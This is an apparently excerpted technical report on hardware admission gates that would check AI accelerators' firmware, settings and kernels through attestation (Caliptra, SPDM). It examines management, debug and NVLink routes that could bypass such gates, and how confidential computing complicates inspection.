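Caliptra gives each chip an identity that also depends on the firmware it runs. The chip starts with a random secret in its fuses, which software can't read. From this secret Caliptra derives a key pair, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half. The ROM then mixes the secret with a hash of the first piece of firmware and a record of whether debugging is unlocked:

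new secret = HMAC(old secret, firmware hash and debug state)

HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can predict without the secret. The new secret yields a new key pair, and the previous key signs a certificate that covers the new pair and lists the measurements. The first piece of firmware repeats the process for the main firmware and hides its own secret from the main firmware.

Changing even one bit of the main firmware gives it a different key and a certificate with a different hash. The altered firmware can't impersonate the original because it never has access to the original's key. Unlocking the chip for debugging also changes the chip's identity. Before unlocking, Caliptra erases its secrets and switches to publicly known test values, and only a full restart restores the normal identity.

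A gate needs similar protection for its own firmware, because an operator who could replace that firmware would control what the gate admits. Ansari notes that the FlexHEG designers recommend building the guarantee processor on an open root of trust, either Caliptra or the similar OpenTitan.

### How a gate would question the accelerator

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard set of messages for proving a device's identity, reporting its measurements and setting up an encrypted session. A measurement is usually a hash of firmware or settings. DMTF, an industry standards group, publishes SPDM, and contributors to the standard include engineers from NVIDIA, AMD and Google. Version 1.4 of DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, released in May 2025, added signature and key-exchange methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

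With these messages, a gate could check an accelerator as follows:

1. The gate blocks all traffic to the accelerator except SPDM messages. The two devices agree on a protocol version and on cryptographic algorithms.
2. The gate requests the accelerator's certificates. It checks that they form an unbroken chain to the manufacturer's root certificate, and that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them.
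3. The gate sends a random number as a challenge. The accelerator signs it along with the earlier messages, using the private key that matches its last certificate. An old recording would contain the wrong number, and a change to an earlier message would make the signature invalid.
4. The gate requests the accelerator's measurements with a new random number, and checks the signature on the reply.
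5. The gate compares the measurements with its approved list. They can cover the ROM, firmware, security version number, hardware and firmware settings, and debug mode.
6. If everything matches, the gate opens the link for ordinary work. It can also set up an encrypted session for later checks.

The gate could not keep the link to an NVIDIA accelerator fully closed until it had checked the firmware, because the host supplies some of that firmware over the same link during start-up. It could instead open the link in two stages. It would first query the security processor and let through only the traffic needed to load approved firmware. It would then request new measurements and, if they were acceptable, start admitting kernels. This works only if the security processor can respond before the GSP firmware is running.

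The gate also has to verify which accelerator is answering. A certificate from NVIDIA shows that the device is genuine, but an operator might forward the challenge to a compliant GPU elsewhere and return its answer. Whoever installs the gate should record the certificate of the accelerator behind it, and the gate should accept only that one. Caliptra adds some protection against thieves who copied a chip's secret before delivery. The owner can permanently add new random data in two small sets of fuses, which gives the chip a new identity that thieves can't reproduce from the stolen secret.

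Keeping the approved list up to date would require some cooperation from manufacturers. DMTF lets them decide what most of the numbered measurements mean, so the gate would need a guide to the measurements for each accelerator model. A document by NVIDIA (2025) describes a standard file format for sharing the expected values, but it covers the company's network devices. If NVIDIA published the same files for its GPUs, an approver could select values for the gate's list from them instead of measuring every firmware version itself.

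### Loaded, intact and free of flaws

A correct answer shows that the accelerator loaded known firmware, but not that the firmware is still intact. If an attacker exploits a bug to change the firmware's behaviour while it runs, the measurement normally stays the same because the device took it when it loaded the code. Repeating the exchange every hour would not reveal the change. Some devices can produce fresh measurements only after a reset, which would interrupt a training run. Physical attacks on the signature check, such as the voltage disturbance described earlier, are another risk, which designers usually reduce with redundant checks and sensors.

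The current version can also hide an important piece of history. Caliptra allows firmware updates without a restart, so a device could move from version A to a flawed version B and then to version C. Version C may be sound, but an attacker could have used the flaw in B to plant something that survives the update. Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative measurement in a protected register. Each time firmware loads, the register changes in the same way:

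new value = hash(old value, measurement of the new firmware)

Going from version A to B to C leaves a different final value in the register than going from A directly to C. The gate can ask for a log of the updates, recompute the value and compare it with the register. The log needs no protection, since a false entry would produce a mismatch. Version B could tamper with other measurements in ordinary memory, but it couldn't erase the evidence that it had run. This evidence lasts only until the next full restart, so the gate would need to keep its own record of earlier versions if they mattered.

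Measurements of the rest of the chip are less certain. In passive mode, each piece of firmware measures the next and sends the result to Caliptra. A compromised piece can send a false measurement of whatever comes after it. The CHIPS Alliance specification lists this threat but leaves the countermeasures entry blank.

#### Independent reviews of firmware

In 2023, OCP started S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), a programme in which approved outside companies examine data-centre hardware and firmware for flaws. NCC Group, a security company, says that a review starts with a threat model, which describes the attacks that the device should withstand. It ends with a short public report, and later reviews cover changes to the firmware. The manufacturer also gets a confidential full report, according to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026). IOActive's most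 demanding type of review also tests resistance to physical attacks.

A S.A.F.E. report doesn't give a pass or fail result. An approver could require one for every firmware version on the gate's list, but would still have to decide which findings were acceptable. A companion standard makes this a little easier by giving reviewers specific requirements to check against. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes these security requirements, which OCP published for each type of device in January 2026. A device can meet every requirement and still contain an undiscovered bug.

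### Which accelerators use these standards?

Secure boot is well established in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, but the public evidence for the open standards is patchy.

| Mechanism | Known use in accelerators |
|---|---|
| Secure boot from ROM | NVIDIA's Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations |
| SPDM | NVIDIA's H100, when it sets up confidential computing |
| S.A.F.E. review | AMD's Instinct MI300X, as a prototype |
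| Caliptra | No accelerator named by late 2025, though NVIDIA and AMD help develop it |
| SPDM Authorization | No accelerator named |

The MI300X entry comes from Microsoft, which described AMD as one of the first companies to prototype a public short report. ABI Research wrote in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* that the vendors it discussed had not yet announced individual products with Caliptra, and it expected activity to accelerate in 2026. A company's work on a standard is therefore weak evidence that its current chips use it.

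A gate could use NVIDIA's own security processor instead of Caliptra, as long as that processor reported enough detail and the approver trusted NVIDIA. The lack of an accelerator with an openly auditable root of trust is a more serious gap for an agreement between states that don't trust each other's companies.

### Stopping an update or refusing the device

If the approver has accepted version 7 of an accelerator's firmware and the manufacturer releases version 8, the gate can block the new version before it reaches the accelerator, or block all work to the accelerator once it reports version 8.

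Blocking an unapproved update is better where possible, because the firmware never runs. The gate has to collect the whole file, which may arrive in many pieces, and compare its hash with the approved list before the accelerator can use it. It also has to be able to parse the manufacturer's update format. It can't block updates that arrive by another route, such as a management bus.

Refusing the device works whatever route the update took, because the gate checks the resulting firmware, but by then that firmware is already running. The accelerator may still have a model in its memory and a connection to other accelerators over NVLink, so closing the host link might not stop its work immediately. The gate would also have to detect the change. SPDM has included notifications since version 1.3, according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), and a device that supports them can report when its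 measurements change or when an update is about to take effect. But a gate shouldn't depend on a notification from firmware that is no longer trusted, so it would need to repeat the full check at intervals and after every reset.

Rollback protection can prevent an operator from undoing an unapproved update. If version 8 is unapproved and raises the counter in the fuses, the accelerator can never run version 7 again, and the gate would refuse the device until the approver accepted version 8 or a later one. An operator could lose the use of many expensive accelerators through an honest mistake, which is another reason to block updates in transit as well as check the installed firmware.

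A newer standard would let the accelerator refuse the update. *SPDM Authorization* (Krishnamurthy and Phuong, 2025) describes how a device can check that whoever requests a protected action, such as installing firmware or changing the device's certificates, has permission for it. The device can hold up to eight credentials, each with a policy that lists what it can authorise. If the approver held the only credential that could activate new firmware, the device could reject an unauthorised update from any connection, including the management bus.

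DMTF published the first version of the standard in December 2025 (*All Published Versions of DSP0289*, 2025). The standard leaves the content of the policies to others, and somebody has to install the first credential in a trusted setting, probably the factory. A chip with this feature would need the gate less for firmware but would still need it for kernels.

### Settings as a third kind of item to approve

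The gate also has to check configuration commands. Most of them set one of a few values, so the gate can use a list of permitted values instead of a list of hashes.

NVIDIA's security processor handles some of these settings. The Linux kernel documentation describes a protocol called Product Reconfiguration Control, in which each setting has an identification number and a 16-bit value. The settings include memory error correction, confidential computing, NVLink and the mode for sharing a GPU among virtual machines. A gate could allow all reads of a setting, but allow a change only if both the setting's number and the new value were on its list.

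Each setting has an active value, which applies now, and a persistent value, which applies after the next start. A gate that checked only the active values could miss a forbidden change waiting for a restart. SPDM similarly lets the gate request the new measurements before a change takes effect, if the device supports it.

The right rule depends on what else the gate is trying to enforce:

| Setting | Why it matters to the gate | Possible rule |
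|---|---|---|
| Debug mode | Can give access to memory and registers, past all other checks | Off, except for approved repairs |
| Partitioning | Divides one GPU into several smaller ones | Only layouts that the gate can track, with one shared operation budget |
| NVLink | Determines which accelerators can exchange data | Only approved groups |
| Confidential computing | Can hide kernels from the gate | Only in a form that the gate can inspect |
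| Clock limits | Affect how much work the chip can do per second | No higher than the speed assumed in the budget |
| Error correction | Reduces errors in calculations and stored code | On |

Clock limits matter because the operation budgets described earlier rely on the chip's peak rate for some kernels. If the operator could raise the clock above the speed assumed in those budgets, the gate would count too few operations.

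Technicians sometimes have a good reason to use debug mode, so checking it against a permitted value isn't enough. The approver could issue a single-use approval for one accelerator, with a sequence number like those in El-Hadedy's gate, so that the operator couldn't reuse the approval after the repair. The gate would keep ordinary work off the accelerator until debugging was off and the device had restarted. Through SPDM, a device can report whether it is in debug mode, whether it has been in debug mode since its last reset, and whether anyone has used the more intrusive kind of debugging since it left the factory. An approver would have to decide whether to trust a repaired accelerator that reports intrusive debugging or require the manufacturer to replace it.

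Some settings are harder to read than those in NVIDIA's protocol. The driver probably sends many of them to the GSP firmware in messages that have no stable format. The gate could also check the resulting settings through SPDM, which has measurement types for hardware and firmware settings, although manufacturers decide which settings to include. Some changes never appear on the link. A GPU constantly adjusts its clock speed to stay within its power and temperature limits, so the gate can approve the limits but has to leave the individual adjustments to the firmware.

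## Which routes into the accelerator avoid the gate?

A data-centre accelerator has several connections besides the host link, and a gate on the host link cannot check what arrives through them. The slow connections, which administrators use to manage the machine, could not carry an AI workload, but they can change the firmware and settings that the gate depends on. The fast connections lead to other accelerators, network cards and drives, and can carry data, and perhaps code or commands, from a device that has no gate.

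I2C, a two-wire bus that servers commonly use for management, carries about 1 megabit per second in one of its faster modes, roughly a millionth of the speed of an H100's host link. Sending Qwen-2.5-7B's 15.23 gigabytes of weights over such a bus would take about 34 hours, but a 50-megabyte firmware file would take less than seven minutes.

Speeds vary between machines. In this table, the figures for NVLink and for a second host are those of the H100.

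| Route | Rough speed | What it can carry | How to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management bus (I2C, SMBus or I3C) | 0.1 to 12.5 megabits per second | Settings, resets and firmware | Run it through a filter that passes readings and blocks unapproved changes |
| Network port of a GPU board's own controller | Often 1 gigabit per second or less | Settings, resets and firmware for the whole board | Connect it only to a filter inside the enclosure |
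| Debug port | Tens of megabits per second | Potentially anything, including code and commands | Disable it permanently, or require the approver's signature to unlock it |
| Links between accelerators | 900 gigabytes per second | Data, and possibly code or commands | Gate every accelerator in the group |
| Network card with direct access to accelerator memory | 100 gigabytes per second | Data, and possibly code or commands | Put the gate next to the accelerator and limit the addresses the card can reach |
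| Drive with direct access to accelerator memory | Around 10 gigabytes per second | Data, and possibly code or commands | As for the network card |
| Second host | Up to 128 gigabytes per second | Everything an ordinary host can send | Leave it unconnected, or make the accelerator reject commands without the gate's key |

### The management controller and its buses

The baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own network connection and can restart the server, read its sensors and update its firmware. DMTF's *Platform Management Communications Infrastructure (PMCI) Architecture White Paper* (2025) describes two standards for management traffic. The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) moves messages between controllers over many kinds of bus, and the Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) defines the meaning of messages such as a request for a temperature reading. Both work before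 the operating system loads and after it crashes.

MCTP can also run over PCIe, so some management messages might cross the host link mixed in with ordinary traffic, and the gate would have to recognise them. The host can also send messages to the BMC, so if the gate stopped the operator's software from changing a setting over the host link, the software might be able to change it through the BMC instead.

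*OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, a draft standard by Blocker, Bodner and other engineers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, lists what cloud companies expect to do through an accelerator's management connection. They want to read the accelerator's temperature and power every second, limit its power use, reset it, restore its default settings and install new firmware.

If the accelerator reset without the gate detecting it, the gate's records of approved code would be wrong. A reset might also undo settings that the approver required, because it restores the defaults.

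Boards that hold several GPUs usually have their own management controller. Blocker and colleagues expect it to have a network connection and to offer Redfish, a web-style interface for managing servers. DMTF's *GPU Profile Use Cases* describes a controller elsewhere in the enclosure that manages the board in this way. In this arrangement, new GPU firmware arrives over the network connection, so it would bypass gates on the GPUs' PCIe links.

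The draft also includes a test function that introduces errors at a chosen address in GPU memory, so that administrators can check whether the system handles them. An approver would want this function turned off in normal use, because the gate relies on approved code staying unchanged.

### Firmware updates that never cross the host link

PLDM includes a standard procedure for installing firmware. The latest version, 1.3, is in DMTF's *Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) for Firmware Update Specification* (2023). According to Donzé (2022), in *Benefits of the Platform Level Data Model for Firmware Update*, DMTF published the first version in 2016, and the server maker HPE has since built the procedure into its management controllers.

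One update can replace much of a chip's firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *PLDM Update Package* describes the update file format for chips that contain Caliptra, the open root of trust. The package holds Caliptra's firmware, a manifest for the rest of the chip's firmware, and the firmware images.

The manufacturer's signature still blocks firmware that the operator wrote, but it doesn't block a genuine manufacturer version that the approver has rejected. The gate would not detect the installation of a rejected version until it next checked the accelerator's measurements.

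### Debug ports

Engineers use a debug port to control a chip directly while they look for faults. The most common type, JTAG, often lets a user stop a processor and read or change its memory. These ports are slow, but that offers little protection, because many kernels are small enough to send through one in well under a second.

The Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.5* (2022) lists debugging as a common requirement for accelerator modules. Using a debug port does not always require opening the server. Arm (2022) describes a JTAG connection between a server's main processor and its BMC, and includes a reference design for remote debugging. Arm's specification covers host processors, but a board designer could connect an accelerator's debug port to the BMC in the same way.

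Manufacturers normally lock debug ports before they ship a chip, and the gate could confirm the lock when it checks the accelerator's other settings.

### Fast links from devices without a gate

GPUs connected by NVLink can read and write each other's memory without involving the host. If one GPU in a group has no gate, the operator can run any program on it, and that program can write data to the memory of the gated GPUs. That data alone can defeat some of the gates' rules. For example, the program could overwrite a model's approved weights after a gate has checked them.

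How the hardware protects memory determines whether the program could also deliver code or commands. A gate can have approved code marked read-only in the page tables of the accelerator it protects, but this would not help if the sender's page tables control where the sender's writes land.

Peer-to-peer DMA creates a similar problem on PCIe. It lets one device read or write another's memory directly, so data from the network or a drive can go straight to a GPU. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA supports such access by other companies' devices, and that each tray of an NVL72 rack has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be empty. They see an empty slot as a possible place for a guarantee processor, but an operator could also put an unapproved device there.

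Traffic from a network card can bypass the gate if the gate is in the wrong place. Servers often connect a GPU and a network card to the same PCIe switch, which links them to the host. If the gate is between the host and the switch, the switch sends the network card's traffic directly to the GPU without passing it through the gate. Wang and colleagues put their ccAI controller directly in front of the accelerator. A gate there, between the switch and the GPU, receives all of the GPU's PCIe traffic and could let the network card write to data buffers but not to code, page tables or command queues.

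Servers already have an input-output memory management unit, which limits which memory a device can access. But the operating system configures it, as El-Hadedy points out, so the operator could change the limits.

A second host would be the most capable route, because it could send the accelerator complete jobs. Many servers have two processors, and some PCIe switches can connect to several hosts and reassign a device from one to another. A gate directly in front of the accelerator would cover all of these hosts, but a separate chip-to-chip connection like the one in the GB200 would need its own gate.

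### Security flaws in management controllers

BMCs have a poor security record. Plumb (July 2026) reported in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* that researchers had found more than 36,000 BMCs exposed to the internet with a 13-year-old flaw in IPMI, an older standard for remote management.

In August, TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that the security company runZero had disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and other manufacturers. The company's scans found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet and another 120,000 on internal networks.

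In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced further runZero findings, this time in OpenBMC, open-source firmware for these controllers. Some of the flaws let an attacker bypass the login check, and others let a user gain extra privileges. Publishing the source code evidently does not guarantee that somebody finds such flaws early.

The usual remedies are to install the manufacturer's updates, turn off IPMI where nobody needs it, and keep BMCs on a separate network that outsiders cannot reach. These measures protect the operator from outsiders, but a gate has to restrain the operator, who already has the BMC's password. If the approver locked the BMC's settings and relied on the lock, the operator could use a flaw of this kind to get around the lock.

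### Closing the routes

The most reliable remedy is to build the machine without the other routes. In WADJET, where the processor can reach only the gate, El-Hadedy also disabled the processor's second port to the programmable logic and limited each of the accelerator's three data ports to its own 128-megabyte region of memory. On a server board, the equivalent is to run every PCIe, management and debug connection to the gate first, inside the enclosure.

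Routes around the gate may be fairly simple to close on plug-in cards. AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* shows that the cards' management bus uses the same edge connector as PCIe, so a gate that fits between the card and its slot could intercept both. The gate would still have to cover any other connectors on the card.

Debug ports are the easiest route to close, because a manufacturer can disable them permanently with a fuse, but then nobody can use them to diagnose a faulty chip. The single-use repair approvals described earlier would keep that option, but the ports would be secure only if the lock had no flaws.

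The accelerator could also accept only commands protected with a key it shares with the gate. Graviton's modified GPU already works like this, although its key belongs to the user. A second host could connect to the accelerator but could not make it run anything, and neither could the operator by moving it to another server. The accelerator would also have to reject direct writes to its code and page tables, since such writes are not commands. Only the manufacturer could add these features.

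It would be safer to leave the BMC outside the enclosure and put a small filter between it and the accelerator than to put the BMC inside and have the approver sign its firmware. A BMC runs a lot of software and accepts network connections, and it has the worst security record of the components. PLDM makes the filter fairly easy to build because it defines readings and controls as separate kinds of object. The filter could pass all readings, and allow a control or a firmware update only if it was on the approved list.

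#### Gating a linked group

None of these measures deals with NVLink, so every accelerator in a linked group needs a gate. If they are all in the same enclosure, it is enough that each has a gate and that no NVLink connection leads outside. If they are not, encryption can keep strangers out. Petrie and Aarne describe how guarantee processors could set this up:

1. Someone declares which accelerators will send data to which others, and gives the identity of each.
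2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its intended recipients. It can use a stored list or request the keys from an outside authority, which can refuse.
3. It generates a random session key, encrypts it separately for each approved recipient and sends it.
4. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.

An accelerator without a guarantee processor never gets a session key, so it can't read the group's traffic, and the other accelerators would reject anything it sent. But each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, so an operator who compromises one accelerator in the group can read and forge messages from every accelerator that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign their past messages with a private key, which would expose forgeries. Some network switches do calculations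 on the data they forward, so they would need keys and guarantee processors too.

The encryption has to happen on NVLink itself, because a gate that handles only the host link could approve the list of members but not encrypt their traffic.

### The cost to maintenance

Operators need these routes because a crashed host can't report that a GPU is overheating. A filter that let readings through would preserve most everyday monitoring. It could also let operators lower a power limit, since that would not help them run forbidden work. It could let them reset an accelerator too, if the gate then repeated its start-up checks.

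Manufacturers' own messages are harder to filter. Blocker and colleagues accept that standard messages will not cover everything. Google's BMC software, for example, has a list of NVIDIA GPU properties that includes power limits, clock speeds and the type of NVLink peer. The filter would have to block any messages that NVIDIA had not documented, and operators would lose whatever information those messages provided.

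Physical repairs are the bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could open an enclosure once it was sealed, but the more accelerators it contains, the sooner one will fail. Suppose each accelerator has a 5% chance of needing a hands-on repair in a given year. An enclosure with eight accelerators would then have a 66% chance of getting through the year without a repair. With 72 accelerators, the chance would be only 2.5%, and the operator should expect three or four repairs.

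One solution is to include spare accelerators and leave the broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would be simpler in an NVL72 rack, where all the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where the chips form a grid and a single failure complicates routing. Smaller enclosures would waste less equipment when they failed, but more links would run outside them and need encryption.

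### Using the control module for guarantee logic

In many newer servers, the BMC is on a plug-in card called a Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). The card separates management and security functions from the motherboard, so engineers can develop them independently of the server's design (Cloudflare, 2023). The Open Compute Project publishes the standard, now at revision 2.2.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a modified DC-SCM could serve as the guarantee processor. It would be relatively easy to fit, since even the NVL72 uses a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections. Modifying it would be less likely to slow the accelerators down than modifying a network card. The module already has access to data such as the board's power use, and because it connects by PCIe, it might be able to read the accelerators' memory.

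Suitable hardware exists. *Project Argus* (Open Compute Project, 2023) describes a module, designed by Cloudflare with Lenovo, that has a hardware root of trust and secure boot for the BMC. Antmicro (2025) has released a fully open-source design that combines an ordinary processor with an FPGA. The guarantee logic could run on the FPGA, separately from the BMC's software, and outsiders could inspect the design.

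The module's weakness, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, is that it is not on the main data path. Like any plug-in card beside that path, it is a poor substitute for a gate on the host link.

A modified BMC module would still complement a gate on the host link well, because the BMC controls the buses that such a gate misses. Blocker and colleagues make the BMC the top-level controller of the management network, and the Open Compute Project is planning a standard for how it communicates with the host processor and other devices during boot and configuration. The modified module could check firmware and settings while the gate checked kernels. It would also need to handle the network port of any GPU board's own controller.

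The module is also designed to be easy to replace. Lenovo's *Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) replacement* gives technicians instructions for removing and installing the module, and an operator could follow them to put an ordinary module back. To prevent this, the gate on the host link could refuse all work until the module proves its identity.

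## Can a gate inspect work that confidential computing encrypts?

A gate on the host link cannot read encrypted kernels or commands unless it has the key. It could refuse all encrypted sessions, but cloud customers rely on encryption to protect medical records, business data and AI models from the company that owns the machines. The alternative is to leave the check to a component that already handles the decrypted code, such as the accelerator.

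### How NVIDIA encrypts the link

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs. It builds on a feature of recent Intel and AMD processors that encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, so that the host's operating system and administrators can't read it. The customer who uses the virtual machine is called the tenant. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the official design, and Gu and colleagues worked out many further details by experiment. A session goes roughly like this:

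1. The host starts a protected virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver runs inside it, out of the operator's reach.
2. The GPU, in confidential mode, hides most of its control registers from the host. It also sets aside most of its memory, perhaps 90%, as a region that the host cannot access.
3. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Each sends the other a public value, and both can calculate the same secret from these values. Somebody who only records the exchange cannot.
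4. The tenant's software checks the GPU's attestation, and only then lets CUDA programs run.
5. To send a kernel or data, the driver encrypts it and copies the result to a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that anyone on the host can read. The GPU fetches the contents, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into its protected memory. Results return the same way.
6. At the end of the session, the GPU clears its memory and destroys the keys.

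Blackwell GPUs don't need the bounce buffer if the host processor supports a newer method in which hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe traffic itself. Any PCIe switch in between has to pass the encrypted packets through, and an ordinary gate could only do the same.

The first release protected only one GPU at a time. NVIDIA later extended protection to servers with eight H100s or H200s, but left NVLink unencrypted for speed. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could read this traffic, although the equipment may be hard to obtain. Eight-GPU Blackwell servers encrypt NVLink too, and NVIDIA reports inference at up to 98% of normal speed. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors as one unit. Since encryption now reduces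 speed so little, a gate has to be designed for operators who use it.

### What remains visible

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, count six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and an H100, which 44 keys protect. They conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". Their experiments found several things that an observer outside the virtual machine can still see:

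- Messages to the GPU System Processor have unencrypted headers with sequence numbers and lengths. A message that takes up more than one slot in the queue often gives away the type of request.
- The driver signs the commands that set up secure queues and clear memory, but does not encrypt them. An observer can read these commands but not change them.
- Timing reveals something about size. Among 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less.
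- A few registers remain readable. Of about 4.2 million positions that the researchers read, 1,042 returned a value other than zero, and NVIDIA has not published what most of them mean.

None of this identifies a kernel. The part of the driver that launches kernels is closed source, but Gu and colleagues infer that the code, launch descriptors and arguments all cross the link encrypted. A gate might guess the type of workload from the amount and timing of the traffic, but it could not compute a hash of the kernel. The gate could still check the firmware and settings, because the GPU's attestation covers them, but the attestation does not list the kernels that run afterwards.

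Confidential mode also affects a gate's other tasks. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that it disables the JTAG debug port and limits the management controller to basic information about the GPU's health, which closes two routes around the gate. But it also turns off the performance counters, because they could reveal what the tenant is doing. An operation budget might depend on those counters. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption and leaves the counters on.

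### Why the two aims conflict

One of NVIDIA's stated goals for confidential computing is that devices inserted into a PCIe connection cannot leak data or code. An admission gate is such a device, so the encryption blocks it from inspecting the work just as it blocks a spy's probe.

The two systems also guard against different people, since a gate has to check the tenant's code as well as the operator's. When an AI developer runs its own models on its own machines, it is both tenant and operator. Encrypting the host link then mainly protects the developer against intruders and dishonest staff, so an approver could more reasonably ask it to turn the encryption off. In a public cloud, turning the encryption off would expose every customer's work to the cloud company.

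### Five ways to check encrypted work

The accelerator is the best place for the check in the long run, because it has to decrypt the code anyway. On existing hardware, the protected virtual machine is the most practical place. In this table, "operator" includes a tenant who helps the operator evade the rules.

| Method | Who must be trusted | What leaks | What the operator could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
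| The gate decrypts and re-encrypts everything | The gate's makers and anyone who can update it | Potentially everything, to whoever controls the gate | Programs that travel as data for approved kernels |
| The gate gets a key for code and commands only | The gate's makers, and the GPU's maker for keeping code and data apart | Kernels and matrix sizes | Model weights, and programs that travel as data |
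| A checker runs in the protected virtual machine | The host processor's maker, and the authors of the driver and checker | The verdict and a hash of the virtual machine's software | Everything, if the operator can forge an attestation |
| The accelerator checks the code | The accelerator's maker | The verdict | Work that exploits a flaw in the chip or in approved code |
| The tenant proves that the kernel's hash is on the list | The designers of the proof system | That the kernel is an approved one | The order, arguments and number of launches |

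#### Opening the session at the gate

Many companies inspect their employees' encrypted web traffic by decrypting it at a device on the company network and encrypting it again. A gate could do the same by exchanging keys separately with the virtual machine and the GPU. ccAI already holds its customers' decrypted code at this point on the link, with their agreement.

The gate couldn't decrypt the traffic secretly. The tenant's software checks that the GPU's certificate comes from NVIDIA, and the gate cannot sign as the GPU. NVIDIA would have to change its driver to accept the gate's certificate, and the tenant would have to agree. The gate could then apply all its usual checks, including hashing the model's weights. It would have to decrypt and re-encrypt all traffic, but PCIe is slow enough that it could keep up. The bigger problem is that one device would have access to every tenant's code,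 prompts and weights, and anyone who subverted its firmware could copy them.

An operator could also add a second layer of encryption. If an approved kernel decrypts data on the GPU, that data is still encrypted when it passes through the gate, so the gate can check only the kernel. The decrypted data might be a task list for one of the interpreter kernels described earlier, and so act as a program that the gate had not checked. The approver would have to refuse any combination of kernels that can turn decrypted data into instructions.

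#### Sharing only the key for code

NVIDIA's H100 already uses 32 separate keys for its copy engines, in eight sets of four. Each set has one key per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating-system kernel. But Gu and colleagues infer that these keys protect GPU kernels as well as data, so a gate that received one today could probably read both.

NVIDIA could reserve one copy engine for code and commands and share only that engine's key with the gate, which would then see the kernels and launch arguments. These would reveal much of the model's architecture, but not its weights or its users' prompts. The GPU would have to block copies from data memory into code memory and refuse to run anything that arrived through another engine. Otherwise the operator could send a forbidden kernel as data and then launch it.

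A shared key would also let a compromised gate forge commands, since the same key encrypts and decrypts. NVIDIA's driver already signs set-up commands without encrypting them. If it did the same for all code, the gate could read the code without a key, and the GPU would reject any forgery. But the cloud company could read the code too, and developers with valuable kernels would probably object.

With either version, the gate cannot enforce a rule about which model runs, because it never sees the weights.

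#### Checking inside the protected virtual machine

A checker inside the virtual machine could examine each kernel before the driver encrypts it. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a checklist for companies that deploy models in protected virtual machines, already includes most of what this approach needs. It specifies a signed software image and an encrypted model. A key service releases the decryption key only after the virtual machine and the GPU pass attestation, and the hash of the virtual machine's system image must be on a list of registered values. Nobody can log in to the virtual machine or open a command line on it. Companies must also test that the system will not work with a modified image or a GPU that is not in confidential mode.

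An approver could register only images that contain its checker, and the gate could open the link only to virtual machines running those images. The attestation must belong to the session about to start, or an operator could present an approved virtual machine's attestation and connect a different machine. To prevent this, the gate could require the attestation to include the virtual machine's public value from the key exchange and check that it matches the value sent over the link.

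The tenant's own programs must not be able to bypass the checker by sending commands directly to the GPU, as they normally do. A monitor like Honeycomb's could prevent this.

This method reveals very little and needs no new accelerators. Its weakness is the host processor, which is outside the enclosure assumed so far. Researchers have recently shown that someone with physical access to a server can use fairly cheap equipment to extract secrets from protected environments, including the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign a valid attestation for a virtual machine that does not exist, and the gate would then open the link to work it cannot read. Petrie and Aarne consider such software relatively fast to deploy, but probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. They think it may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company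 would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks.

#### Checking inside the accelerator

Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, describe ITX, a set of extensions to an accelerator made by Graphcore, a British chip company. With ITX, the accelerator decrypts and authenticates its own code, so nobody has to trust the host. A job goes through these steps:

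1. The model's developer compiles the whole job on a separate, trusted computer. The compiler produces encrypted program files and a manifest, which describes the job and includes the program's expected hash.
2. The developer and the owners of the training data upload their encrypted files to the host. A security chip next to the accelerator switches it to a trusted mode, clears its memory and shuts out the host.
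3. The security chip signs a report on the accelerator's settings and the manifest. The developer and the data owners check the report and release their decryption keys to the security chip.
4. The accelerator fetches the program in blocks of one kilobyte. Circuits on the path from the PCIe connection decrypt each block and check that nobody has altered it, and a small loader checks that the blocks arrive in the right order.
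5. The loader computes a hash of the complete program, and the security chip compares it with the manifest. If they differ, the job stops.

ITX suits whole-job approval because Graphcore's compiler decides in advance what each of the accelerator's 1,472 cores will do and when data will move. The program's hash therefore covers the order of the work as well as the code. On a GPU, the host software controls the order while the job runs.

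An approver could be one more party whose key a job needs before it can start. Vaswani and colleagues suggest that parties who distrust each other could all review the source code, compile it themselves and confirm that they get the same files, and an approver could do the same. The security chip's firmware would have to require the approver's agreement for every job, and Graphcore would have to remove the accelerator's normal mode, in which it runs whatever the host sends.

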